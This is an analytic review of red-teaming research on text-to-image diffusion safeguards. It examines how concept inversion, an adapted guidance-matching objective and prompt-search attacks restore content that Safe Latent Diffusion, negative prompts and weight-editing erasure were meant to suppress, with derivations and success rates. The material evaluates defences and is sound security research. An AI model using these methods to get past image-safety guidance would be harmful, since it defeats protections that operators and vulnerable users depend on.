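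It isn't clear how many hosted services accept users' embeddings. An attacker who has the public model could generate the same image at home, so attacking a service that runs it gains them little, though the operator's safeguard would still have failed. If the service runs a private model, the attacker has only an approximate copy, and results obtained with full access probably overstate the danger.

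Most people use image generators through a text box, which limits them to the embeddings in the model's dictionary. Concept inversion optimises a vector that may lie far from all of these embeddings, so a successful attack doesn't show that some text prompt would also work. A prompt may still work when concept inversion fails, because the attack typically adjusts one vector in a short sentence, while a prompt can combine many words.

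Schramowski and colleagues mention a four-year-old as a possible user, and for that child, results on ordinary prompts matter far more than either outcome. They suggest combining the Max setting with the separate image checker for applications that involve children. The checker also makes sense against attackers, since an embedding that counteracts the safety term doesn't by itself fool a classifier that inspects the finished picture.

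Some services also limit the number of attempts. *Erased but Exploitable* (2026) studies this situation, in which the attacker sees only the returned images and has a fixed budget of prompts. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts would be

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p = 2\%$, the chance of at least one success is about 18% in 10 attempts and 87% in 100. An attacker who learns from earlier images should do better. Limiting attempts can therefore protect a service considerably even when a successful input exists, and a test with full access doesn't measure that protection.

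### Did the model keep the concept?

Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) doesn't change the model's weights, so the model keeps its ability to generate unsafe content whether or not an attack succeeds. A successful attack shows only that SLD's safety term failed to suppress that content.

A successful attack on an edited model has two possible explanations. The edit may have left the concept in the weights, where embeddings other than that of its name can still trigger it. Pham and colleagues favour this explanation. Alternatively, optimising on the example images may have built the concept from other things the model can draw.

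The alternative is worth taking seriously because Gal and colleagues designed textual inversion to reproduce objects that a model had never seen. Their model had learned mugs and skulls, though not their particular skull-shaped mug. Similarly, a model that could no longer draw churches might still be able to draw towers, pointed windows and graveyards. If example images and one adjustable vector were enough to build a church from these, even removing every church from the training data wouldn't reliably prevent the model from drawing one.

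Pham and colleagues ran two control experiments to check whether textual inversion can do this. In one, they tried to learn embeddings for four film characters in the unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4. They searched LAION-5B, the source of the model's training images, for pictures similar to each character and found many duplicates for Sonic and Miles Morales, few pictures of Gwen Stacy and none of Spider-Man 2099. Textual inversion worked markedly worse for Gwen Stacy and Spider-Man 2099 than for the other two.

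This comparison is a better test of concepts that are rare in the training data than of concepts that are absent from it. Pham and colleagues say the pictures are missing because a film introduced Spider-Man 2099 after LAION-5B was released. But he has appeared in Marvel comics since 1992, so the model may have been trained on other versions of him, and it was certainly trained on many pictures of Spider-Man. Characters also differ in how hard they are to draw, and four examples are too few to average out those differences.

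In the other experiment, Pham and colleagues controlled the training data directly by training two small diffusion models from scratch on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained one model on all ten digits and the other on every digit except zero. They then used textual inversion to make each model produce zeros, and it worked worse on the model trained without them. The difference can't come from some digits being harder to draw than others, because both models had to draw the same digit.

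The digit experiment differs from the Stable Diffusion case in two important ways. A model trained on nine digits has few parts from which to build a tenth, while a model trained on billions of captioned images has far more, so it should be better at assembling something unfamiliar. The experiment also compares a model that learned zeros with one that never did, whereas the question here is about a model that learned a concept and was then edited. *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors* (2024) includes a digit model that learned zeros and then had them suppressed. Running the same inversion on all three types would show whether the edited model behaves more like the one that kept zeros or the one that never learned them.

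Pham and colleagues present both controls as sample images, without scores, which limits what we can infer from a successful attack. Let $a$ be the chance that inversion succeeds when a model has kept the concept, and $b$ the chance that it succeeds when the model has lost it. After a success, the odds that the model kept the concept are $a/b$ times what they were before. Suppose the odds were even beforehand and $a$ is 0.9. A success then raises the probability that the model kept the concept to 75% if $b$ is 0.3, and to about 95% if $b$ is 0.05. The controls suggest that $b$ is smaller than $a$, but not by how much.

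A learned embedding that is far from the embedding of the concept's name isn't a sign that the optimisation invented the concept, because a model can evidently have many unrelated-looking embeddings for something it has learned. *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors* used textual inversion to find 50 embeddings for Van Gogh's style and compared their directions with that of his name's embedding. The cosine similarities, which would be 1 for identical directions, centred around zero, even though Stable Diffusion 1.4 readily produces Van Gogh's style from his name.

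Pham and colleagues also used embeddings learned on defended models in the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, and these again produced the erased style. For edited models, this is some evidence that the embedding relies on information stored in both versions rather than on an accident of the edit. The embedding could still be assembling the style from parts, since both versions can generate those parts. For SLD, the result is no evidence of either, because SLD has the same weights as the original and only adds a safety term.

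*Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) searches for starting noise instead of an embedding. It takes pictures of an erased concept and works backwards to find noise from which the edited model would reproduce them. This makes it even more of a risk that the picture comes from the search rather than the model, because the starting noise in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 16,384 numbers, compared with 768 in a token embedding, and can carry a good deal of the image itself. A model that could draw churches only from extremely improbable noise would hardly have kept the concept in any useful sense. The paper therefore also measures how likely the noise was to occur by chance, and compares it with the noise recovered for a set of reference images.

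They found that models edited with each of the erasure methods they tested could still produce the concept accurately from fairly likely noise, and that the likelihoods for erased and reference images overlapped. This supports Pham and colleagues' explanation with a measured comparison that their own controls lack. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) examines the same issue for Erased Stable Diffusion and Unified Concept Editing by testing whether their effects can be reversed. For now, retained knowledge is the more likely explanation when an edited model redraws a common object, such as a church, that appeared many times in the original model's training data. A successful inversion is much weaker evidence of retained knowledge when the object is rare or the model could easily assemble it from familiar parts.

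## How the attack counteracts the guidance term

Pham and colleagues ran ordinary textual inversion, the simplest form of concept inversion, on five kinds of weight-edited model. In most cases, it found embeddings that made the models generate the erased concepts again. The same procedure failed against the negative prompt and SLD, so they changed the optimisation objective. With the new objective, an image classifier's recognition rate for ten everyday objects under SLD's Medium setting rose from 23.0% to 79.5%, compared with 77.9% for the model with no safeguard.

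Researchers still use the attack as a standard test, often under the abbreviation CCE. *TINA* (2026) groups it with attacks that search the continuous space of embeddings rather than look for alternative wordings. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) compares erasure methods using four attacks, including CCE.

### Why ordinary textual inversion fails

Textual inversion searches for the embedding that best helps the network predict the noise added to some photographs. Weight-level erasure edits this network, so the loss already reflects the edit's effect on the concept. The optimisation can therefore find a way around the edit even if the attacker knows nothing about it.

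Guidance leaves the network unchanged and combines its predictions only during image generation. Textual inversion generates no images during the optimisation; it adds noise to a photograph and checks a single prediction. The loss is therefore the same with or without SLD. The optimisation produces an embedding that works like the word "church" in the undefended model, and the guidance then suppresses the embedding much as it suppresses the word.

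Take again the element of the latent for which the network predicts 0.10 without a prompt and 0.50 for the unwanted concept, which is now "church". With a guidance scale of 7.5 and no safeguard, a request for a church gives

$$0.10 + 7.5\,(0.50 - 0.10) = 3.10$$

Suppose ordinary textual inversion found an embedding that also gives exactly 0.50. With "church" as the negative prompt, the combined prediction would be

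$$0.50 + 7.5\,(0.50 - 0.50) = 0.50$$

The amplification is gone, and only the plain prediction for "church" remains. In practice, a learned embedding won't match the word so exactly. If it gave 0.40, the combined prediction would be −0.25, which is further from the concept than the prediction with no prompt at all. The negative prompt cancels what the embedding has in common with the word and multiplies the differences by 7.5. These might be the weather or camera angle in the example photographs.

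Pham and colleagues give no figures for this failure, and it may be only partial. In *Prompting4Debugging*, Chin, Jiang and colleagues (2023) tested unadapted textual inversion on sexual content against a negative prompt and SLD's Strong and Max settings. The attack succeeded in 8% to 36% of cases, where success meant that a classifier flagged at least one of three images.

### The adapted objective

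At each step, the sampling program uses only the combined prediction. If two programs start from the same noise and always arrive at the same combined prediction, they produce the same picture, no matter how each one calculated it. An attacker can therefore aim to make the guarded prediction with the learned embedding match the unguarded prediction for the concept:

$$v_* = \arg\min_v \; \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon_{\text{guarded}}(z_t, c(v)) - \epsilon_{\text{unguarded}}(z_t, c_S) \rVert^2\,\right]$$

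Here $c(v)$ is the encoded sentence containing the learned embedding $v$, and $c_S$ is the encoded name of the concept that the guidance suppresses. The unguarded prediction is ordinary classifier-free guidance towards $c_S$. The guarded prediction is what the defended program would compute with either the negative-prompt formula or SLD's. Chin and colleagues independently used the same idea of matching predictions to search for text prompts.

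The target is now another output of the same network instead of the noise added to a photograph. The photographs only supply the noisy latents on which the attack compares the two predictions. The attack therefore needs a model that generates the concept when the prompt names it. When the defense is safety guidance, the attacker always has such a model, because removing the safety term from the defended model leaves the original model.

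This formula puts two objectives from Pham and colleagues into the notation of the SLD equations, because their own notation is inconsistent. In the 2023 version of their paper, they use $c$ for both the suppressed concept and the learned placeholder. Taken literally, their negative-prompt objective subtracts a prediction from itself where the learned embedding should appear, which leaves nothing to optimise. The ICLR 2024 version corrects this by writing $c_*$ for the placeholder.

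Both versions also misstate SLD's safety term. They compute it from the prediction for the user's prompt instead of the prediction for the unwanted concept, which Schramowski and colleagues use. If SLD worked that way, a full correction would cancel whatever the user asked for, even if it had nothing to do with the unwanted concept. This is probably an error in the write-up, since Pham and colleagues applied SLD with its developers' public code. The recognition rates come from generated images, so an error in the printed formula doesn't affect them.

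### How far the embedding has to overshoot

One can work out from the formula what the learned embedding would have to do. The derivation below isn't in the paper. Let $d$ be the concept direction, the shift in the noise prediction that the concept's name causes:

$$d = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_S) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t)$$

For the negative prompt, an exact match requires

$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_S) + s_g\left(\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c(v)) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_S)\right) = \epsilon_\theta(z_t) + s_g\, d$$

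The left side is the guarded prediction with the learned embedding, and the right side is the unguarded prediction for the concept. Solving for the learned embedding's prediction gives

$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c(v)) = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_S) + \frac{s_g - 1}{s_g}\, d$$

Pham and colleagues write the guidance scale $s_g$ as $\alpha$, so in their notation the fraction is $(\alpha - 1)/\alpha$. At a scale of 7.5, it is 6.5/7.5, or about 0.87. The learned embedding therefore has to shift the prediction about 1.87 times as far as the word "church" does. For the element in the example, it has to produce a value of about 0.85 instead of 0.50.

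Raising the guidance scale doesn't help the defender much. The fraction rises from 0.50 at a scale of 2 to 0.80 at 5 and 0.95 at 20, but it never reaches 1.

The match also doesn't have to be exact. If the learned embedding shifts the prediction by $k$ times the concept direction, the guarded program behaves like ordinary guidance towards the concept at a scale of $1 + s_g(k - 1)$. For $s_g = 7.5$:

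| Shift caused by the learned embedding ($k$) | Effective guidance scale towards the concept |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | −2.75 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 1.2 | 2.50 |
| 1.5 | 4.75 |
| 1.87 | 7.50 |

An embedding that achieves only part of the overshoot may still produce a recognisable church, because the model is guided towards one, though less strongly.

For SLD, the condition is even simpler. SLD subtracts the safety term $\gamma$ from the shift that the prompt causes, so the learned embedding has to add it back:

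$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c(v)) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t) = d + \gamma$$

Where SLD applies its full correction without momentum, $\gamma$ equals $d$, so the embedding has to overshoot by 100% of the concept direction, to a prediction of 0.90 in the example. Under the Strong and Max settings, momentum can double a correction that continues in the same direction, and the required overshoot approaches 200%, or a prediction of 1.30. The required overshoot therefore changes during generation, and a single embedding has to meet it throughout.

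The algebra gives a reason to expect Medium to be easier to counteract than Max. Medium's threshold test excludes any element where the prompt's prediction is more than 0.01 above the concept's. If the learned embedding overshoots upwards in an element, SLD stops correcting that element, apart from any momentum left over from earlier steps. Only elements that overshoot downwards still receive the full correction. Under Max, the threshold is 1.0, so SLD continues to correct nearly all elements, whichever way they overshoot.

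### Whether such an embedding exists

The derivation gives the prediction the network would have to make, but there may be no embedding that produces it. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the attacker can adjust 768 numbers, while each noise prediction has 16,384. The condition would also have to hold for every noisy latent and at every step. An exact solution is extremely unlikely, so the attack's success depends on how close an embedding can get to one.

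Only an experiment can show whether a learned embedding can make the network overshoot its prediction for "church". It may not be possible, because the network learned to predict noise accurately, and overshooting should usually give a worse estimate of the noise in a picture of a church. Nothing in training rewarded the network for responding to any caption this way. However, the learned embedding doesn't have to resemble a word, and training put few constraints on how the network responds to vectors unlike any it had seen.

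The derivation predicts that if an embedding fully counteracts the negative prompt, it will shift the network's output 1.87 times as far as the word does. In the undefended model at the same scale of 7.5, the embedding should therefore produce images like those the word produces at a guidance scale of 14. People commonly use scales this high, so these should still be ordinary pictures of the concept. An embedding learned against SLD did work in the original model, but this is only weak support, because an ordinary embedding would work there too. Pham and colleagues' results show how often the concept reappears in images, but not how much further than the word the embeddings shift the output. Comparing the two shifts directly, on the same noisy latents, would be more informative.

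### The obstacle of momentum

SLD's momentum causes a further difficulty because it makes each safety term depend on the earlier ones. Ordinary textual inversion can evaluate the loss at a single randomly chosen denoising step, but calculating SLD's full safety term at step 40 requires the terms from the previous 39 steps.

Computing the guidance terms from earlier steps takes time, but the main problem is memory. The learned embedding affects those terms too, because SLD compares the prompt's prediction with the concept's to decide which elements to correct. Calculating exactly how a small change in the embedding would affect the loss therefore requires storing the network's intermediate results from all those steps. With dozens of steps, these results can exceed a graphics processor's memory.

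Pham and colleagues therefore calculate the safety terms at only some steps, evenly spaced, and use them to approximate the running average. They observed that with more memory, the approximation improved and the attack counteracted the guidance more effectively, but they give no figures.

SLD's own formulas suggest why a partial history can be enough. If one substitutes the safety term into the formula for the average, each new step multiplies the contribution of the older terms by

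$$\beta_m + (1 - \beta_m)\, s_m$$

At each step, the weight of earlier terms in the momentum is multiplied by 0.58 under Medium and by 0.85 under Strong and Max. After ten steps, a term keeps less than 1% of its original weight under Medium, but about 20% under Strong and Max. Momentum under Medium therefore depends almost entirely on the last few steps, while approximating it under the stronger settings requires a longer history.

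The attack also approximates the latents. During generation, each latent results from the guided steps before it, but the attack uses photographs with added noise, as textual inversion does. An embedding could match the target well on these latents and less well on those produced during generation, so the attack has to be tested by checking whether the concept appears in newly generated images.

### Recognition of everyday objects

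Pham and colleagues prompted each defended model first with an object's name and then with the learned embedding. For the two guidance methods, the table shows the percentage of images for which the classifier's top prediction was the right object.

| Object | No safeguard | Negative prompt, before attack | Negative prompt, after attack | SLD-Medium, before attack | SLD-Medium, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
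| Cassette player | 6.4 | 4.0 | 9.4 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| Chain saw | 68.6 | 4.0 | 82.8 | 0.8 | 86.6 |
| Church | 79.6 | 25.4 | 78.4 | 20.6 | 72.0 |
| English springer | 93.6 | 27.0 | 90.4 | 24.6 | 96.4 |
| French horn | 99.3 | 62.4 | 99.0 | 17.0 | 97.6 |
| Garbage truck | 83.2 | 39.4 | 84.6 | 19.8 | 94.8 |
| Gas pump | 76.6 | 18.0 | 79.6 | 12.8 | 75.6 |
| Golf ball | 96.2 | 45.2 | 88.4 | 60.2 | 98.8 |
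| Parachute | 96.2 | 32.8 | 77.2 | 52.8 | 95.8 |
| Tench | 79.6 | 27.6 | 72.6 | 20.6 | 75.4 |
| **Average** | **77.9** | **28.6** | **76.2** | **23.0** | **79.5** |

Even before the attack, guidance suppressed some objects poorly. The classifier still recognised 62.4% of French horns under the negative prompt and 60.2% of golf balls under SLD-Medium. Pham and colleagues therefore overstate how well guidance works when they conclude that all seven defences are effective when a prompt names the concept. The derivation probably explains the negative prompt's poor result. When the user's prompt and the negative prompt describe the same thing, they largely cancel, which reduces the effective guidance scale from 7.5 to about 1 but doesn't push the image away from the object.

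After the attack, the average recognition rate under each method was within two percentage points of the undefended model's. The rate under SLD was slightly higher than the undefended model's, mainly because of chain saws and garbage trucks. The classifier recognised 86.6% of chain saws made with the learned embedding, compared with 68.6% when the undefended model received the word. The example photographs may have led the embedding to produce clearer views of a chain saw than the word does. The largest shortfall was for parachutes under the negative prompt, where the classifier recognised 77.2%, compared with 96.2% for the undefended model.

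Of the five weight-editing methods, Erased Stable Diffusion and Unified Concept Editing appeared earlier. The other three are:

- Forget-Me-Not, which trains the network to reduce its cross-attention to the concept's name
- Ablating Concepts, which trains it to treat the concept's name like that of another, harmless concept
- Selective Amnesia, which trains it to draw substitute images for the concept while limiting changes to weights that matter for other images

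For the everyday objects, Pham and colleagues used kangaroos as the replacement in all three, so a model that had "forgotten" churches learned from pictures of kangaroos instead.

The next table compares average recognition, in percent, of the film actors Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie across all seven defences. A celebrity detector from the image site GIPHY measured recognition.

| Defence | Objects, before attack | Objects, after attack | Celebrities, before attack | Celebrities, after attack |
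|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 0.2 | 60.1 | 0.4 | 60.7 |
| Unified Concept Editing | 2.9 | 59.4 | 0.0 | 62.3 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 3.9 | 44.6 | 0.3 | 47.0 |
| Ablating Concepts | 0.04 | 45.5 | 1.9 | 76.6 |
| Selective Amnesia | 10.6 | 40.3 | 4.8 | 67.1 |
| Negative prompt | 28.6 | 76.2 | 44.7 | 73.2 |
| SLD-Medium | 23.0 | 79.5 | 5.0 | 72.3 |
| No safeguard | 77.9 | – | 90.9 | – |

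For objects, both guidance methods ended with higher recognition than any of the edited models. For celebrities, one of the edited models, Ablating Concepts, ended highest at 76.6%, and no attack reached the undefended model's 90.9%. The celebrity test used only two faces, so small differences between the methods mean little.

In Pham and colleagues' results, recognition of objects rose from 9.9% to 57.9% across all seven methods. The conference version reports an increase from 13.68% to 68.8% "across all methods", but those figures are averages for only the four methods in its main table.

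Pham and colleagues' claim that the attack can "fully" circumvent all seven methods is too strong. With Forget-Me-Not, the attack brought back no recognisable churches or English springers, and chain saws reached only 0.2%. With Selective Amnesia, chain saws reached 2.0%. Pham and colleagues found that models on which the attack worked poorly could also be poor at drawing unrelated things, so the edit may have damaged those models more generally instead of removing only the target concept.

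### Art styles and sexual content

For art styles, the 50 raters each gave 96 scores, from 1 to 5, after seeing five of the artist's real works. The average score for the four methods in the main comparison rose from 1.31 before the attack to 3.85 after it, according to the conference version. The paper reports testing six styles but lists one artist twice, so there appear to be five.

The raters gave the attack's images higher scores than the undefended model's images. The attack learned from actual works by each artist, while the undefended model was given only the artist's name, so the higher scores don't mean that the defences improved the model's knowledge of the styles. Any overlap between the works the attack learned from and those shown to the raters would have raised the attack's scores further.

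For sexual content, Pham and colleagues report the average number of exposed body parts that NudeNet detected. Across the seven defences, the attack raised this average from 26.2 to 170.9. The undefended model averaged 99.8, but that isn't directly comparable with the figure after the attack, because the attack added a request for the concept to all 4,703 I2P prompts, most of which hadn't produced it before. The result also varied a lot between defences. For Selective Amnesia, the average rose only from 2.5 to 5.

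Pham and colleagues also tested whether the learned embeddings work in new prompts, such as one that puts the concept in a different scene. Gal and colleagues had used CLIP, a model that scores how well images and texts match, to measure this for ordinary textual inversion. On a similar test, the defended models scored close to the original Stable Diffusion, so the embeddings do more than reproduce the example photographs.

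### What remains unknown about stronger settings

The biggest gap in these results is at SLD's strongest setting, Max. Pham and colleagues report in their appendix that they used Max's values when optimising the embeddings against SLD, but their tables give recognition rates only for Medium. If they used the same embeddings for those tables, they tested the attack against a weaker defence than the one they optimised it for. Its success would then suggest that an attacker doesn't need to know the operator's exact setting, but it wouldn't show that the attack also works against Max.

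The comparison between settings consists of sample images of art styles. The attack reportedly counteracted Weak, Medium and, in most cases, Strong, while Max was the hardest to overcome. This is consistent with the formulas, but a few sample images aren't enough to determine whether the attack succeeds half the time under Max or almost never.

Pham and colleagues add that Max can completely change what an image shows. Judging its resistance would require recognition rates under Max before and after the attack, and a test of how well harmless prompts still work. A low rate of parachutes would be less impressive if a request for a parachute over a lake no longer produced the lake either.

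The choice of model also limits the findings. All the recognition rates above come from Stable Diffusion 1.4, released in 2022, although an appendix to the conference version has results for Stable Diffusion 2.0. Newer models may respond differently to unusual embeddings, and the derivation can't show how.

The object tests also differ from SLD's normal use because their safety description named only the object that the attack was trying to restore. The default description combines 20 concepts. The learned embedding would still have to add back the safety term, but that term's direction would mix these concepts and might oppose each one less strongly. If so, the attack would counteract the default description more easily than the single names in these tests.

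## Why a defence that is hard to attack may still not be robust

Pham and colleagues described SLD as the hardest of the seven defences to circumvent. But once they had adapted their attack, the classifier recognised objects under SLD's Medium setting about as often as with no safeguard. A defence can therefore be hard to attack and still prevent little once a working attack exists.

Adapting the attack was difficult, but it only has to be done once. The result is a list of 768 numbers that anyone can copy and use without understanding how guidance works. A defence that is hard to attack gives lasting protection only if each attacker has to repeat the work, or has to repeat it for each image.

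When a defence is hard to attack, test results are also hard to interpret. An attack can fail because no input defeats the defence or because the search missed the inputs that do, and the measured success rate is the same in both cases.

### Obfuscated gradients

Researchers met this problem earlier with image classifiers. A classifier may label a photograph of a cat as a toaster after changes to the pixels that no person would notice, and the altered photograph is called an adversarial example. Attackers usually find one by following the gradient, which describes how a small change in each pixel would alter the classifier's loss. A defence that makes the gradient useless to an attacker can therefore score well in tests even though the adversarial examples still exist.

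Suppose a defence rounds the brightness of every pixel to one of ten levels before it classifies the picture. Most tiny changes disappear in the rounding, so the gradient is zero and an attacker can't use it to search for a change that fools the classifier. A slightly larger change still survives the rounding and may fool the classifier as easily as before.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner called this effect obfuscated gradients, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). They examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference that were supposed to withstand attackers with full access. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the paper develops ways to overcome each type. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) defines the types as follows:

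- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because part of the defence is not differentiable (like the rounding) or is numerically unstable.
- Stochastic gradients vary from one calculation to the next, because the defence randomises the network or its input.
- Exploding or vanishing gradients become far too large or too small, often because the defence runs a network repeatedly and feeds each output into the next run.

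One warning sign is an attack that does better with less information. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) describes the usual version, in which attacks without access to the network's internals succeed while attacks with full access fail. An attacker with full access can do everything the other attacker can, so a worse result means that the search went wrong. Checking for such signs isn't enough, however. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat a list of five common signs as a sufficient test, although some defences with obfuscated gradients don't show them.

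Adaptive attacks test a defence better, but they can still miss weaknesses. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen published defences that had already been tested with adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen. The researchers conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and must be carefully tuned to each defence.

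Tuning an attack to a guided diffusion model has to start with the objective. The loss must include the guidance, and a lower loss must mean that more of the concept appears in the finished image. Ordinary textual inversion meets neither condition against SLD.

### Whether SLD obfuscates its gradients

SLD's formula suggests that most of its gradients are usable. For nearly every element of the latent, the factor $\mu$ is either 0 or 1, and a tiny change in the learned embedding $v$ doesn't alter it. The safety term then shifts the guarded prediction by a fixed amount. Leaving momentum aside, the gradient is

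$$\frac{\partial \bar{\epsilon}_\theta}{\partial v} = s_g \, \frac{\partial \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c(v))}{\partial v}$$

This is exactly the gradient of ordinary classifier-free guidance, with no safety term. SLD shifts the prediction but does not change how it varies with the embedding. The same equation always holds for the negative prompt, because that method has no threshold.

SLD does have exceptions, which are small regions of shattered gradients where $\mu$ changes. In the earlier example, an element has a prediction of 0.10 without a prompt and 0.50 for the unwanted concept, and the Medium threshold is 0.01. As the learned embedding's prediction rises past 0.51, SLD stops correcting the element, and the guarded prediction jumps from about 0.18 to about 3.18. The gradient does not reflect this jump. Between 0.499 and 0.501, $\mu$ drops from 1 to 0 and returns to 1, so the gradient there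 is about 400 times its usual size. Momentum also makes the prediction depend on a chain of earlier network runs, as in the third type, but the influence of each earlier step fades.

None of this explains why the first attack failed, because ordinary textual inversion correctly calculated the gradient of an objective that left out SLD's guidance. When Pham and colleagues included the guidance, the gradient was good enough to restore recognition almost completely under Medium. SLD therefore mostly doesn't fit the definition of obfuscated gradients, but a tester who relied on the first attack would have drawn the same false conclusion as the developers of those seven classifier defences.

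### Searching for text prompts

Three studies from 2023 searched for text prompts instead of free embeddings. They tested models based on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0, so they are now mainly of historical interest, but they show how much a defence's apparent strength depends on the attack used to test it.

Chin and colleagues started with prompts that produced unwanted content in the undefended model but not in the defended one. For each prompt, they searched for another text that would bring the defended model's noise prediction close to the undefended model's prediction for the original. One version composed a new text, and the other inserted extra words into the original. They then generated three images for each prompt and counted the defence as having failed if a classifier flagged any of them.

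With the two versions combined, the failure rate for sexual content was 66.6% for Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the weight-edited model, 55.3% for SLD's Strong setting, 52.7% for its Max setting and 41.0% for the negative prompt. Guidance therefore seemed harder to defeat than erasure. Chin and colleagues credited "text filters" in the guidance methods with limiting the texts the search could explore. The term refers to the safety guidance itself and is misleading, because neither SLD nor the negative prompt screens any words.

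They then searched for prompts with the guidance switched off and tested them with it switched back on. The table shows the failure rates in percent.

| Defence | Prompts tested | New text, guidance in search | New text, guidance left out | Inserted words, guidance in search | Inserted words, guidance left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 361 | 50.7 | – | 47.2 | – |
| SLD-Strong | 112 | 34.0 | 50.3 | 37.8 | 42.8 |
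| SLD-Max | 204 | 25.7 | 41.0 | 38.7 | 39.1 |
| Negative prompt | 209 | 25.4 | 27.9 | 20.4 | 32.5 |

The search did better in all six comparisons when it ignored the defence, although one of the gains was about one prompt. With newly composed texts, the gap between Strong and ESD almost disappeared. Chin and colleagues called the effect "information obfuscation", by analogy with obfuscated gradients. Both are warning signs, in this case because an attack improved when it had less information about its target.

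Another sign is that the search sometimes did little better than chance. Against the negative prompt, inserting random words gave a failure rate of 18.2%, compared with 20.4% for words optimised by a search that included the guidance. The real gap is probably somewhat larger, because Chin and colleagues found more false positives among the images from random words. Still, we can learn little about the defence from a search that barely improves on random words.

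This looks like the opposite of what Pham and colleagues found, since they had to include the guidance to succeed. The inputs may explain the difference. Pham and colleagues could adjust a vector smoothly, whereas a text search has to jump from one word to another, and a gradient is a much poorer guide to jumps. The objective may also have mattered. Chin and colleagues' published formula compares the guarded prediction with the original prompt's prediction before classifier-free guidance amplifies it. If their code did the same, even a perfect match would only give images like those at a guidance scale of 1, which follow the prompt weakly. Pham and colleagues used the amplified prediction as their target.

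The failure rates also have different denominators. Chin and colleagues tested each defence only on the prompts that it had blocked before the attack, and ESD had blocked many more than SLD. Both defences used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and started from the same 854 prompts, so we can compare how many prompts each still blocked after the combined attack. ESD did best by this count, with about 121, compared with about 97 for SLD-Max and 50 for SLD-Strong. The negative prompt doesn't belong in this comparison because Chin and colleagues ran it on Stable Diffusion 2.0. Its low failure rate may be due as much to that version's filtered training data as to the guidance.

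The prompts worked reliably once found. Chin and colleagues tried each newly composed prompt with ten fresh random seeds. Prompts found against SLD-Max produced an unwanted image for 9.6 of the ten seeds on average, compared with 7.4 for those found against ESD. When another group timed the same attack, finding one prompt took roughly half an hour on a single graphics processor. That delay matters much less to someone who can reuse a prompt than to someone who needs a new one for every image.

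### Prompts prepared without the defended model

Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2023), in *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable Are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?*, prepared prompts with a method that needs only a text encoder and does not use any defended model. The method compares pairs of sentences that differ in a single concept. For example, one sentence might describe a street with a bicycle and the other the same street without one. The average difference between the encodings serves as a direction for the concept. The method adds a multiple of this direction to the encoding of an ordinary prompt, then searches for words whose encoding is close to the result.

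Every defence therefore received the same prepared prompts, so this was a fixed-prompt test. The table shows the attack success rate in percent, based on one image per prompt. The test used 95 prompts for sexual content, each 16 tokens long after the attack, and 250 longer prompts for violence.

| Defence | Sexual content, original prompts | Sexual content, Ring-A-Bell | Violence, original prompts | Violence, Ring-A-Bell |
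|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 52.6 | 93.7 | 60.4 | 96.4 |
| ESD | 12.6 | 35.8 | 42.4 | 54.0 |
| SLD-Medium | 30.5 | 91.6 | 34.0 | 76.4 |
| SLD-Strong | 12.6 | 61.1 | 20.8 | 50.0 |
| SLD-Max | 2.1 | 42.1 | 16.0 | 19.2 |
| Negative prompt | 4.2 | 34.7 | 28.0 | 80.0 |

For sexual content, Medium gave almost no protection against these prompts. This agrees with the recovery of everyday objects under the same setting, even though Hsu and colleagues didn't fit their prompts to SLD. The reason may be that adding a multiple of the concept's direction resembles the overshoot that counteracts guidance, but this is a guess, because an exaggerated text encoding needn't produce an exaggerated noise prediction. The results also cover stronger settings, for which Pham and colleagues gave only sample images. Strong and Max resisted better than Medium, in the order that SLD's formulas suggest, but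 Max still failed on 40 of the 95 prompts. A prompt search that took Max into account might defeat it more often.

The three lowest rates for sexual content are too close to rank. ESD failed on 34 prompts and the negative prompt on 33. SLD-Max's six additional failures could easily be due to chance in a sample of this size.

For violence, the order changes completely. SLD-Max had by far the lowest rate, barely higher than for the original prompts, while the negative prompt's rate rose from 28.0% to 80.0%. Q16 probably flagged some of Max's images wrongly, but the result is still good evidence that these prompts did little against Max. The result may also reflect how each operator described violence. The negative prompt and ESD used the same eight words, which may have missed much of what Q16 detects.

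Even for a single type of content, the ranking of the defences depended on how the researchers searched for words. When Hsu and colleagues switched to another search procedure with the same goal, the attack's success rate for sexual content fell from 35.8% to 11.6% against ESD and rose from 34.7% to 56.8% against the negative prompt. The two defences therefore looked about equally strong under the first procedure, but ESD looked much stronger under the second.

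### An attack that tested only the Max setting

*To Generate or Not?* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) introduced an attack called UnlearnDiffAtk, mainly to test models with edited weights. The only safety guidance it tested was SLD's Max setting. The attack searches for a few words to put in front of a prompt so that the defended model becomes good at predicting the noise in a picture of the unwanted concept. This is the objective of textual inversion, but with real words instead of a free vector. As published, the attack therefore does not account for SLD's guidance.

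It still succeeded often, perhaps because many unusual rewordings get past the guidance even without optimisation. The table gives Zhang and colleagues' attack success rates in percent.

| Content | Prompts | ESD | SLD-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 142 | 76.1 | 82.4 |
| Violence | 756 | 80.8 | 62.6 |
| Illegal activity | 727 | 85.0 | 82.8 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that ESD is more robust than SLD, but their figures support this only for sexual content. SLD-Max did much better than ESD on violence and slightly better on illegal activity.

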